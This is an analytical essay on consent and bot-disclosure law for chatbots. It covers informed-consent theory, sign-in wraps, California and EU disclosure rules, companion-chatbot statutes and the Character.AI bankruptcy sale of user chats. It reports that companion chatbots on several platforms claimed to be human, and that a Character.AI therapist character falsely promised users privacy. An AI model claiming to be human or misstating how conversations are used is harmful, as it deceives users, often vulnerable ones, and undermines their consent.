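# Consent and disclosure when people interact with AI systems: bot-disclosure laws and terms of service

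## What would it mean to consent to dealing with an AI system?

A person who opens a chatbot usually sees two kinds of notice. One is a statement that the other party is an AI system, which a growing number of laws require. The other is the terms of service, a contract with the company behind the chatbot, which the user accepts by pressing a button or just by carrying on. Either can be taken for consent because the company displayed the information and the user went ahead. Informed consent, a term from medicine and medical research, is stricter. It means permission given by a competent person who has learned what matters, understands it and is free to refuse.

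It matters whether the permission is real, because consent changes what other people may do. A patient's consent makes a surgeon's incision treatment rather than battery. *Murky Consent* (Solove, 2024) calls this effect "moral magic", a phrase borrowed from the legal theorist Heidi Hurd, and observes that nearly all privacy laws depend on it. Once a person consents, a company may lawfully collect and use data that would otherwise be off limits.

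### The medical standard

Doctors were late to adopt the idea of informed consent. Nir Eyal's *Informed Consent*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes ancient Greek medical writings associated with Hippocrates that advise physicians to "conceal most things from the patient". This changed after the Second World War with the Nuremberg Code, a set of standards for judging the doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners, which made the subject's voluntary consent essential. In the United States, *The Belmont Report* (National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, 1979) found wide agreement on three elements of consent: information, comprehension and voluntariness. *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* (Faden and Beauchamp, 1986) gives the fuller list common in the bioethics literature, which adds competence and the act of consent itself. According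 to Eyal's article, the textbook Beauchamp wrote with James Childress lists seven elements, including the professional's recommendation, and splits the act of consent into a decision and an authorisation.

The disclosure condition requires researchers to explain the procedure, its purpose, its risks and likely benefits, and any alternatives. They must also let the subject ask questions and leave at any time. They don't have to disclose every fact; one common legal test is what a reasonable patient would find pertinent. Comprehension is a separate condition because people often fail to take in what they are told. Eyal gives the example of placebo-controlled drug trials, where many participants hear a plain-language explanation and still don't appreciate that they might not receive the drug, or that the trial's purpose is to gain knowledge rather than to cure them.

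Voluntariness rules out threats, and also offers so excessive or improper that they amount to undue influence. Competence is the ability to perform a particular task, here the task of deciding. A patient may be competent to agree to a simple procedure and not to a complicated one, or may lose competence during a manic episode and regain it afterwards. (The law often draws the line by age, which matters a great deal for children who use chatbots.)

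Authorisation is easy to overlook. To authorise something, a person must knowingly use her own authority to give someone else the right to act, and take on some responsibility for what follows. Faden and Beauchamp compare some patients to a child who submits to a spanking from the school principal without giving permission for it.

Their main example is a kidney transplant. Carol and Martie are nineteen-year-old identical twins. Martie was born with only one kidney, and a car accident leaves her in desperate need of another. Carol, who has known for years that Martie might need a transplant, discusses it in detail with the transplant team and with friends, then agrees to donate. It is hard to think of a better informed or more deliberate decision. But the age of consent to surgery in their state is twenty-one. The twins' parents, who were in Nepal at the time, are furious that nobody consulted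 them and decide to sue the hospital for an unauthorised operation.

### Two senses of consent

On Faden and Beauchamp's account, Carol gave informed consent in one sense of the term but not in another. In the first sense, informed consent is an autonomous authorisation, in which a person with substantial understanding, and substantially free of control by others, intentionally gives permission. In the second sense, which they also call effective consent, it is whatever satisfies the rules of the institution concerned, and Carol was two years too young under those rules.

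Consent can also be legally valid when the patient did not understand what they were agreeing to. Under a North Carolina statute, a signed form counts as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood it, even if the actual patient did not. A patient who received no explanation can also "consent" for legal purposes if a reasonable person would have agreed after receiving one.

Institutions tend towards the second sense because a court can usually establish what a doctor told a patient, while what the patient understood is much harder to prove. The rules therefore focus on the conduct of the person seeking consent, above all on disclosure. Jay Katz, a critic whom Faden and Beauchamp discuss at length, complained that American courts had in effect given doctors only a duty to warn and called it informed consent. Yet disclosure isn't necessary for consent in the first sense. A surgeon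 about to undergo an operation that she performs every week can give informed consent without being told anything about it.

Institutional rules still have value, and Faden and Beauchamp judge them against the benchmark of autonomous authorisation. Other things being equal, they consider one set of consent rules morally better than another if it yields more autonomous authorisations, turns away fewer people who have made one (Carol), and lets through fewer people who have not (the North Carolina patient). They accept that cost and fairness to professionals also count, so a sensible rule may depart from the ideal, but whoever defends the departure has to justify it. The test applies quite easily to chatbots. A company may hold an enforceable agreement with a user who has authorised nothing in the first sense, and any notice or button can be judged by how often that happens.

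### What is there to agree to?

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Eyal defines consent as agreement to another person's doing something "under a certain description". For example, a patient who agrees to an examination has not agreed to surgery. A chatbot user has at least three separate things to agree to: dealing with a machine at all, the company's use of whatever the user types, and the risks of the conversation, such as bad advice or an attachment that becomes hard to give up.

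In an invented but ordinary case, a man whose landlord is keeping his deposit goes to a chatbot's website for help with a letter. He enters his email address, presses "Continue" without opening the link to the terms in the small print below, and starts typing. He came to use a chatbot, so he knows he is dealing with a machine. Like the surgeon, he can consent to that much without any notice.

A user who skips the link to an AI company's terms knows almost nothing about how the company uses his words. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, for example, mention human review, let users opt out of having their conversations used for training, and warn that answers may be inaccurate. The privacy policy, which explains how the company collects and uses personal information, is not part of these terms, so even a user who reads them has a second document to open.

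When the man signed up, he wanted a letter and could hardly have described the risks of the conversation. If three months later he is talking to the same program every night about his divorce, he is running a risk he never considered at sign-up, and nobody has asked for his consent again. *Technological folie à deux*, an article on how chatbots and their users may amplify each other's beliefs, notes that the line between practical help, companionship and therapy is blurry, and that one person's use can shift over time. The article presents belief amplification as a theoretical risk, probably gravest for people already vulnerable to mental illness, and calls for research into how it arises. Users should be told about this risk even though it is uncertain. Bioethicists do accept consent to a treatment with undiscovered side effects, but a reasonable patient would want to hear about a risk that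 researchers already suspect.

People usually accept terms through what lawyers call a clickwrap or a sign-in wrap. A clickwrap is a contract that a person accepts by ticking a box or pressing a button that says they agree. A sign-in wrap is a contract that a person supposedly accepts by signing up or continuing, with the terms behind a link. The man with the deposit encountered a sign-in wrap. OpenAI's European terms provide for both routes, since a contract forms when the user confirms acceptance or "otherwise" uses the service. Whether a court would enforce either one is a question about consent in the institutional sense.

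*How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) classifies terms of service and privacy policies as consent and pop-ups as disclosure, but acknowledges that the line can blur. In November 2024, WhatsApp's first-use notice for Meta AI said that Meta may use people's AI messages to improve the quality of its AI. The notice put this information about data use where users had some chance of seeing it. It is still only disclosure, and a user who taps past it may have authorised no more than someone who ignored a link to the terms.

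A user who knows they are talking to a machine may still not know its purpose. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which some participants got a plain chat window. Others first had to spend at least ten seconds on a page stating that they were about to talk to an AI chatbot and not a person, and banners repeated this throughout the chat. A third group saw notices that also disclosed that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion and would present facts, data and expert opinions to do so. Disclosing the persuasive intent reduced persuasion, which suggests that people could use this information and that the word "AI" alone does not convey it.

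*Evaluating the Quality of Psychotherapy Conversational Agents* scores therapy chatbots on whether they disclose at the start that they aren't human, explain their role, avoid posing as professionals, and identify the type of therapy they draw on. A user who knew only that a chatbot wasn't human could still have no basis for deciding whether to rely on it.

The things a person consents to also affect one another. According to the review *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, people who see a chatbot as more humanlike worry less about privacy and are more willing to disclose personal information. A survey also found less concern about privacy among people who had emotional conversations with AI than among those who used it for tasks. So a user who considered neither attachment nor data use at sign-up can become attached to a chatbot and then be less careful with his data.

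### Is medicine the wrong yardstick?

One objection is that using software is unlike having surgery, so medical standards of consent may not apply. Faden and Beauchamp kept the term "informed consent" for medicine and research, and noted that people who deal in contracts and leases tend to speak of "express written consent" instead. Eyal points out that in most commercial transactions, the law requires neither full disclosure nor a check that the customer has understood.

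Chomanski and Lauwaert (2023), in *Online consent*, defend the objection on philosophical grounds. They argue against the view, which they trace to earlier work by Solove, that online consent is not meaningful because people don't read privacy policies, don't understand them if they do, and lack the background to judge them anyway. They appeal to a right not to know, which they take from medical ethics. Suppose a devout Jehovah's Witness asks his doctor to do everything possible, and adds that he does not want to hear whether this will involve a transfusion. His consent is uninformed but seems valid. They argue that a user who clicks "I agree" without reading is doing much the same. This may well be a reasonable choice, too. They cite a 2008 estimate that reading online privacy policies in full would cost more than $780 billion in lost productive time. Users are also not entirely uninformed.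 In one survey they cite, 89% of respondents knew that Google gathers personal information about them, though respondents knew less about what Google does with it.

This argument is better than it may sound. Chomanski and Lauwaert answer only the objection that users are ignorant, leaving aside whether they are free or competent enough to consent, and they allow that other considerations can outweigh the right. But the argument is harder to apply to chatbots because the patient in the example knows roughly what he is declining to hear. Chomanski and Lauwaert agree that his consent would be suspect if he had no idea that a transfusion was likely. Most people who use a search engine probably know roughly what they are declining to hear about tracking. The man with the deposit, however, had never heard of the risk of attachment, so he cannot have waived information about it.

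Medicine does not apply one standard of consent to every procedure. A nurse can draw blood from a patient who holds out an arm, without explaining the remote risks of a clean needle, but surgery requires the full consent procedure. Eyal concludes that the case for robust consent grows with the risk and impact of the intervention, and with how conflicted and unsupervised the practitioner is. The National Commission likewise held that the more serious the risks, the stronger the investigator's obligation to make sure that the subject has understood them. By this standard, using a chatbot that suggests recipes requires about as little consent as a blood draw. When a chatbot serves as companion or therapist to a lonely person, and the company behind it has an interest in his coming back, the consent required is much closer to that for surgery.

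People can use the same chatbot, accepted with the same click, for both low-stakes and high-stakes purposes. A standard of consent that rises with the stakes needs some way to detect when they have risen, which a single screen at sign-up cannot provide.

Scholars also disagree about how a stricter standard would work. In *Defending Consent in Privacy Law*, Frischmann and Rajtmajer (2026) propose "demonstrably informed consent", which would require the company to produce reliable evidence that a person actually understands the terms that matter. They point out that companies already build this kind of friction into online ethics training, and preliminary experiments lead them to think it is feasible for consent. They identify five contexts where they find the case for it strong. Chomanski and Lauwaert had earlier described a similar device, a reading-comprehension test that customers must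 pass before agreeing, as a possible violation of the right not to know. Their concern seems reasonable for a recipe app, but a few questions seem a small imposition when a misunderstanding could damage someone's health.

Other scholars want to rely less on consent. Levinson and Pozen's *Disconsents* (2026) describes a US legal system that relies more and more on consent while doubts grow about whether it works. In *Protecting Consumers in a Post-Consent World*, Lemley reports that many privacy scholars are abandoning the "notice and consent" model because it does so little to protect privacy. Eyal offers some support from medical ethics. In research on anonymised health records, the main danger is a security breach, a risk few patients could assess, so signing a consent form adds little protection. He looks to law, better security and democratic decisions instead. Few users could probably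 assess the risks in much of what happens to a chatbot conversation after they press "Enter", so their consent probably adds little protection there too.

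## When must an AI system say that it is not human?

A disclosure duty is a legal duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system. At best, it secures their consent to dealing with a machine, which is only one of the things a chatbot user might agree to. Writing even this duty into law is harder than it sounds, because lawmakers have to decide whether intent to deceive matters and how to treat a chatbot that opens with a notice that it is an AI but later claims to be a person.

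### California's B.O.T. Act

California's B.O.T. Act has been in force since July 2019. Its author introduced it after the 2016 US elections, and the law firm Perkins Coie concludes from the legislative history that it was aimed at deceptive bots in commerce and politics. An association of business trial lawyers cites an example from the legislature's analysis, in which sellers offered bots in bulk to people who wanted to inflate their follower counts (ABTL, 2019).

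The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018) prohibits only a narrow range of deceptive uses of bots, which it defines as automated accounts where all or substantially all of the actions or posts are not the result of a person. A violation requires someone to use a bot to communicate online with a person in California, intending to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity. Whoever uses the bot must also do so to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the communication, with the aim of encouraging a purchase or sale or influencing a vote in an election.

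The law also requires deception about the content of the communication, which is easy to miss. If a shop runs a bot called Dave that poses as a satisfied customer and recommends a mattress, the shop is deceiving people about the recommendation as well as about Dave, because Dave has never used the mattress. If Dave only gives the correct price and dimensions, the shop has still hidden that Dave is a bot, but a prosecutor would probably struggle to find any deception about content.

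The Act also has a safe harbour for a person who discloses that the bot is a bot. That person is not liable if the disclosure is clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform the people the bot deals with. So the Act is really a ban on a particular kind of fraud rather than a general duty to disclose.

Other states require less proof. In Maine, according to DLA Piper (2026), a business must disclose a bot whenever the bot may mislead consumers into thinking it is human, and a plaintiff need not show that anyone was misled. New Jersey's law covers only the sale or advertising of merchandise and real estate, but it requires disclosure at the start of the interaction.

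Guides to the B.O.T. Act differ on whether it applies only to sites with at least ten million monthly US visitors. That figure appears only in the Act's definition of an "online platform". The prohibition covers communication "online", which the Act defines as any public-facing website or app, with no minimum size. The term "online platform" otherwise appears only in a clause stating that the Act imposes no duty on the platforms' service providers, such as web hosts. The definition may be left over from an earlier version of the bill, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1001* (2018), which would have required platforms to let users report undisclosed bots and to respond to the reports.

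The Act does not specify an enforcer or a penalty. In Perkins Coie's interpretation, individuals cannot sue under it, but the state's Attorney General can act under California's Unfair Competition Law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. It is unclear whether anyone has enforced the Act.

### AB 410 and the free-speech objection

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have kept the existing prohibition and added a duty to disclose that applied regardless of the bot's purpose or any intent to deceive. Anyone using a bot to communicate autonomously would have had to ensure that it disclosed that it was a bot at first contact, answered truthfully when asked, and did not try to mislead anyone about its identity. The bill covered only bots that a reasonable person could take for human. Public prosecutors would have enforced it, with a penalty of $1,000 per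 violation. LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025) records that the Assembly passed the bill 77 to 2 and that a Senate committee held it on 29 August 2025.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had objected that a disclosure rule for all bots, not just malicious or deceptive ones, serves no significant interest and violates the First Amendment. It argued that some chatbots, such as a help page that returns pre-written answers, are people's speech put through a program, and that humans also write the code for more sophisticated ones. Another group, Oakland Privacy, was concerned about anonymity because whistleblowers might one day rely on bots. One of its members had built a bot that posted on Twitter whenever surveillance technology appeared on a local council's agenda.

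The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *AB 410* (2025), offers two replies. The first is that a generative model differs from a help page because its developers feed it data and don't write the rules that produce its answers, so those answers are only weakly connected to any human's expression. The committee drew on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media, in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested in a concurring opinion that technology may weaken that connection. The committee conceded that a person could tune a model so closely to their own views that its output amounts to their speech.

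Its other reply is that a disclosure rule leaves a bot free to talk about anything, and that courts review such rules less strictly than restrictions on speech and routinely uphold them. This argument seems better because it works even if a chatbot's output is somebody's protected speech. It also partly answers the concern about anonymity, since a label reading "bot" does not name the owner, although enforcing the rule against an account that denies being a bot could mean finding out who runs it.

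### Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people are informed that they are dealing with AI. The duty does not depend on intent or purpose. A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The duty applies to free services, to companies outside the EU that offer a chatbot there, and to chatbots that were already on the market when it took effect. The two exceptions are systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime, and cases where it is obvious that one is dealing with AI.

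Most of the detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. In an accompanying communication, the European Commission (2026) approved the text only as a draft, to apply once formally adopted in all languages. The Commission seems to have adopted it since. Its web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, describes the guidelines as adopted and offers them in every official EU language except Romanian, but gives no adoption date.

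A provider that relies on the obviousness exception must show that it applies. Under the guidelines, the provider works out whose point of view counts in two steps. It first considers who is likely to encounter the system, including people it wasn't aiming at. It then considers how well-informed, observant and circumspect an average member of that audience is. If the audience is likely to include children, elderly people or people with disabilities, the provider must expect less of that average member. The exception applies only if such a person would have almost no doubt that they were dealing with AI.

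A coding assistant available only to professional developers passes this test, and so does a computer-controlled character in a single-player video game, if players of every kind can tell what it is. A helpdesk chatbot fails because customers may think that a human is replying. The Commission adds that people who know that chatbots exist may not recognise one when they use it. It also rules out the exception for systems open to a public that includes vulnerable people for whom it is less obvious that they are interacting with AI. A general-purpose chatbot will therefore usually need a notice, even though many of its users know what they are using.

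The notice must be clear, meaning that people will notice and understand it, and distinguishable from the information around it. A sentence in the terms of service is neither, since users can easily miss it and often don't read the terms at all. The Commission also considers some vaguer signals inadequate, such as calling the chatbot an "assistant", stating that "this system uses LLMs" (large language models, the technology behind most chatbots), or saying generally that services on a website use AI.

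In most cases, one prominent notice before the first interaction is likely to be enough. The Commission doesn't want notices everywhere, because people stop seeing them ("banner blindness"). But it considers reminders during use likely to be necessary in riskier contexts, such as conversations with children or people in emotional distress, advice on money, law or health, and AI companions to which users may become attached. By this standard, a man who asks a chatbot for one letter about a deposit needs one notice, but he probably needs reminders if he is discussing his divorce with it every night three months later.

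Under the guidelines, a chatbot should also disclose what it is whenever someone asks or seems confused about it. Article 50(1) doesn't mention questions, but the Commission derives this from the duty to keep people informed. That reading is sensible, because someone who asks either wasn't informed by the first notice or has forgotten it.

AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking and negotiating, deal with people who never chose to use them. If the man with the withheld deposit has a chatbot draft his letter and then sends it himself, the duty to disclose does not extend to the landlord, because a human passed the text on. If he lets an agent email the landlord and negotiate, the Commission expects it to disclose that it is AI and that it is acting for the tenant. Providers often cannot know in advance whom an agent will deal with, and in that case they should build it to identify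 itself wherever it is reasonably likely to interact with a person.

Enforcement is also much more clearly defined than under the B.O.T. Act. National authorities and the EU's AI Office supervise compliance, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

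### The companion-chatbot laws

American states have concentrated on companion chatbots, which are AI systems built to, or able to, meet social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. By 1 September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on them, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect on different dates in 2027. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) gives 1 January for Oregon and 1 July for Nebraska.

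California's law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), covers any system that is "capable of" meeting a user's social needs, which could well include a general-purpose chatbot. It excludes bots used only for customer service or technical help, along with some video game characters and voice-activated speakers. The company must give clear notice that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would otherwise believe it was. It must always tell users it knows to be minors that they are talking to AI, and in a continuing conversation it must remind them and suggest a break at least every three hours.

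All twelve laws require a clear and conspicuous disclosure, but they differ on how often it must appear. Some states require it at the start, while others require repeated or persistent notices in long conversations. Whether reminders help companion users is disputed. The laws also differ on what a chatbot may claim to be.

| Law | Whom the company must tell | Extra duties towards minors | Ban on claiming to be human | In effect |
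|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Users, if a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human | Notice in every case; a reminder at least every three hours | None | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York | Users generally | None | None | Yes |
| Washington, HB 2225 | Users generally | Yes | Yes, for all users | From 2027 |

Washington's ban is the strictest of its kind. Tobey and colleagues explain that several other states prohibit a chatbot from presenting itself as human only when the user is a minor.

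Unlike the B.O.T. Act, California's law lets individuals enforce it. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees. Oregon's law also lets individuals sue, with damages of $1,000 per violation.

### When the chatbot says yes

In November 2026, the legal scholar Andelka Phillips reported in *The Ticker Tape* how chatbots on five platforms answered when she asked whether they were human. Pi said that it was an AI. On Nastia, one character said that it was "not quite human" and had no body, while another claimed to be "fully flesh and blood". Two characters on Character.ai said that they were human, one of them while playing Oscar Wilde. A chatbot on Nomi said that it "definitely" thought it was human, and one on Kindroid, playing a time traveller, said that it was "mostly" human.

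In total, the seven chatbots made five claims to be human. Phillips's sample is far too small to show how common such answers are, and some of the characters were plainly in the middle of a story. But it shows that companion chatbots still gave these answers in late 2026, ten months after California's law took effect and three months after Article 50(1) did.

Suppose a companion app shows every new user a clear notice that its characters are AI. Months later, an adult user who is lonely and a little unsure asks her favourite character whether it is human, and it says yes. Would that answer be unlawful?

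The B.O.T. Act almost certainly doesn't help her. The character wasn't selling anything or discussing an election. A prosecutor could argue that the lie helps keep her paying for a subscription, but would still have to prove that the company intended to mislead her, even though nobody at the company wrote the sentence. The company would also claim the safe harbour on the basis of its notice.

Under SB 243 the outcome is less certain, but the company has a good defence. The law requires a notification when a reasonable person would be misled, and the company gave one. It does not expressly require a truthful answer to her question. Her lawyer might reply that a notice is hardly clear if the chatbot later contradicts it, which is a fair point, though a court might not accept it. The reminders would help a child somewhat, but a child who asks just after one could believe the character's answer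 for almost three hours before the next. AB 410 would have closed this gap by requiring a truthful answer.

From 2027, Washington's HB 2225 requires a company to prevent its chatbots from expressly claiming to be human. Telling users earlier that a chatbot is not human does not satisfy this requirement.

The company would also have trouble in the EU. On the Commission's reading, Article 50(1) requires disclosure whenever a user asks about the system's nature, and a companion app probably needs to give reminders even when users don't ask. The obviousness exception is little use to an app open to the general public, and her question suggests that it isn't obvious to her that she is talking to an AI. The company could still argue in court that the Commission's guidelines go further than the Act.

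A companion chatbot that plays Oscar Wilde is a harder case. Wilde died in 1900, so a user who picks him presumably knows that he isn't on the other end, and might be annoyed if the chatbot broke character to explain that it was software. But "Are you human?" can be part of the game or a sincere question, and the company often can't tell which. The EU rules may allow a solution, because the guidelines let providers choose how to disclose. A prominent label beside the reply could inform the user while the chatbot stays in character, although the label would have to be clear enough to outweigh the reply. Washington's rule leaves less room for this, since it concerns the chatbot's own claim to be human.

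## Does clicking "I agree" amount to consent to how a chatbot uses conversations?

Companies explain what they do with chatbot conversations in their terms of service and privacy policies, not in the label that identifies the chatbot as AI. A notice buried in these documents doesn't satisfy Article 50 of the EU AI Act, but American contract law is less strict.

### When American courts hold users to online terms

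The Ninth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, restated its test for sign-in wraps in August 2026. Under California law, the website must give reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms, and the user must then do something that unambiguously shows agreement, such as clicking a button. A clickwrap usually passes because ticking a box beside "I agree" shows agreement in this way, but it is harder to predict whether a sign-in wrap will pass.

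*Keebaugh v. Warner Bros. Entertainment Inc* (2024) concerned a mobile game whose players had to get past a screen that read "By tapping 'Play,' I agree to the Terms of Service." A lower court had found this notice inadequate, but the Ninth Circuit disagreed and upheld the terms.

In *Chabolla v. ClassPass, Inc* (2025), the Ninth Circuit held that a customer who clicked through a landing page and three further screens to buy a subscription had not agreed to ClassPass's terms. The court found that the notice on the first two pages was not conspicuous enough and that, whatever she might have noticed on the other two, she never unambiguously agreed. One judge dissented. According to the law firm Fenwick's *That's a Wrap*, the text was small and grey, placed away from where a customer would look, and its wording didn't match the button. *Remember When the Ninth Circuit Rejected Classpass' TOS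 Formation?* (Goldman, 2026) describes a later case against the same company in which a district court found the terms binding.

The test concerns fonts, placement and the wording of buttons, so nobody had to show that the players of the game had understood the terms or opened them. In another case, the Ninth Circuit (2025) called the theory behind the test "constructive notice", meaning that the law treats people as knowing what a reasonable person would have noticed. If the small print below the "Continue" button told the man with the withheld deposit that pressing it meant agreeing to the terms, and he could easily see it, a court would probably hold him to them. He would have consented in Faden and Beauchamp's institutional sense without knowing anything about what the terms said.

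Hardly anyone knows what the terms they accept say. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch tested this in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, an experiment in which 543 university students signed up for a fictitious social network called NameDrop. An average adult would need about half an hour to read its privacy policy, which ran to almost 8,000 words, and about another quarter of an hour to read its terms of service. Given a "quick join" option, 74% skipped the privacy policy. Those who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on it, and participants spent an average of 51 seconds on the terms. The terms included a clause requiring users to give up their first-born child as payment for the service, and another about sharing data with employers and the US National Security Agency. By the researchers' count, 98% missed these clauses. A patient choosing a therapy app may be more careful than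 a student joining a social network, but the result still matters unless the difference is very large.

### What chatbot companies' terms allow

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) compared the privacy policies of six leading American AI developers. All six appeared to train their models on customers' chats by default, and some kept the chats indefinitely. Developers may also train on uploaded files and on health information that people disclose in chats. The policies often left out essential information about the companies' practices, so even a careful reader would not have fully understood what the companies did.

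OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), updated in September, still makes training on conversations the default, with an opt-out. When a user deletes a conversation, OpenAI removes it from its systems within 30 days. Exceptions include chats that the company has already stripped of identifying details and separated from the account for training. The company also uses personal data to personalise advertisements for people on its free and cheapest plans, depending on their settings. If OpenAI went bankrupt, it could transfer users' data to a successor "along with other assets".

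In August 2025 Anthropic moved some way towards asking users for consent. It announced that users of its Claude chatbot would have to choose whether to allow training on their chats, although the switch on the pop-up was already set to "on". If they allowed it, Anthropic would keep their chats for up to five years; otherwise, it would keep them for 30 days. According to ABC News' *One Tech Tip*, an older guide to opting out, Google kept adults' conversations with Gemini for 18 months by default, let human reviewers see them, and warned people not to type anything confidential.

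An opt-out gives some control to people who find it. But someone who never opens the settings page hasn't authorised training on their conversations by leaving the default unchanged, just as a patient doesn't authorise an operation by failing to object to a form he hasn't seen.

### European data protection and American wiretap law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets a much higher standard for consent, fairly close to the medical standard. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. A pre-ticked box doesn't count, and people must be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it.

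However, a company often doesn't need consent. Consent is one of six lawful bases for using personal data under the GDPR. Another is the company's "legitimate interests", provided that the individual's interests and rights don't outweigh them. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted in December 2024 that this basis can in principle cover training AI models. The company then doesn't have to ask first, but users have a right to object. Character.AI seems to offer something similar. According to the privacy company DeleteMe, it lets users in the UK and the European Economic Area opt out of training.

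The GDPR has stricter rules for health data. A company can't use them unless a special exception applies, such as explicit consent, and legitimate interests are not one of the exceptions. A message about depression is health data, and the company receives it mixed in with messages about recipes and football.

In April 2025, the Italian data protection authority fined Luka, the American company that makes the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million. It found that when it blocked Replika from using Italians' data in February 2023, Luka had failed to identify a lawful basis for what it did with their data. The authority therefore didn't have to decide whether users had truly consented. It also criticised the privacy policy and the lack of age checks, and opened a separate inquiry into how Luka had trained the model behind Replika. It is unclear how that inquiry ended, or whether Luka has challenged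 the fine.

In the United States, wiretap law separately requires consent to record a conversation. Federal law generally permits a recording if one party agrees, while California requires everyone's agreement. In *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2022), a man filled in an online insurance form while another company's software recorded what he did, and he accepted the privacy policy only at the end. The Ninth Circuit held that California law required his consent beforehand. This rule is most useful against outsiders, such as a software vendor that records what customers type into a shop's chat window. A chatbot company can usually answer that it was a party to the conversation and so can't have eavesdropped on it.

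### One message about depression

Suppose a 40-year-old woman signs up for Character.AI in 2025. It is a companion platform where users talk to invented characters. She tells a "therapist" character that she has been depressed since the spring and hasn't told her husband.

The user accepted the terms at sign-up. If the notice was conspicuous enough, a court would find that she had a contract with the company. She knew she was joining an entertainment app, but probably little else.

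By the time she typed the message, the character itself may have told her something about privacy. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes a therapist character's promise to consumer groups during testing: "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." The privacy policy, however, asked users not to include sensitive personal information, according to Terms.Law's (2026) automated review of the version in force since July 2026. If consent is agreement to something under a certain description, she agreed to a private talk with a kind of therapist. The company could point to the policy, which described something else, but its own product had contradicted that policy while she was deciding what to say.

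The next use is training. The tracking site ConductAtlas quotes a clause that allows the company to use information "to train our artificial intelligence/machine learning models", and Terms.Law found no opt-out open to every user. She has therefore agreed to training in the contractual sense. Unlike participants in medical research, who may leave at any time, she can't fully withdraw her agreement, because deleting a chat doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it.

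On 1 July 2026 the company updated its privacy policy. The US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, later pointed out that the company was trying to sell its assets at the time. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* that the office called the policy "ambiguous". It wanted the company to establish whether earlier versions had mentioned transfers in a sale, and how it had told users about changes. These questions matter because under bankruptcy law, if a company's policy forbids passing on personal information, a sale must either respect the policy or go through a special review. The policy that counts is the one in force on the day of the bankruptcy filing, which the woman may never have seen.

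Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October and sought to sell substantially all its assets free of other people's claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that the company argued its policy already permitted the transfer of user data. The policy provided for disclosing "certain information" in connection with a sale of company assets, but it also stated that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". A lawyer can probably reconcile these statements, but a user who had read only the second would reasonably think that her messages were not for sale.

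On 16 November, the company signed a $10 million contract with a first bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, found that the contract required a court order transferring the chats "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". The company's promises in the contract about users' privacy and consent would lapse once the sale closed.

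Forty-two attorneys general objected to a plan to sell Character.AI users' chats, and the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) sets out their case. The proposed sale covered the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million registered to minors, and each chat was linked to a profile and an IP address. The buyer would not have had to follow the old privacy policy or honour deletion requests, and could have resold the data. By the end of November the court had ordered an independent privacy ombudsman to review any sale of user data, according to a statement from North Carolina's attorney general reported in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

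Smirks and Pangs won the December auction with a bid of over $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denies that this is a sale to a data buyer. It says user information will move with the platform so that people can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, and that the accounts and data of under-18s are excluded. It describes the buyer as committed to its privacy standards but mentions no term that would hold the buyer to them. The court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December.

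If the judge approves the sale, the woman's message will go to a company that did not exist when she wrote it. The sale also includes the models and whatever they learned from her. The attorneys general objected to the terms as they stood before the auction. The ombudsman or the judge may still add conditions, but even then the woman will have agreed only by clicking at sign-up.

### How much weight can consent bear?

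Solove has argued since 2013 that even people who read everything can't manage their privacy by making choices one at a time, because there are too many companies and much of the harm comes from combining data that seemed harmless separately. *Murky Consent* proposes that the law treat most such consent as a fiction that gives companies limited permission, rather than try to make it genuine. Companies that rely on it would have duties, including loyalty and the avoidance of unreasonable risk. Under that approach, the woman's click might let Character.AI store her message so that the character could reply, but it would be a weak basis for selling the message.

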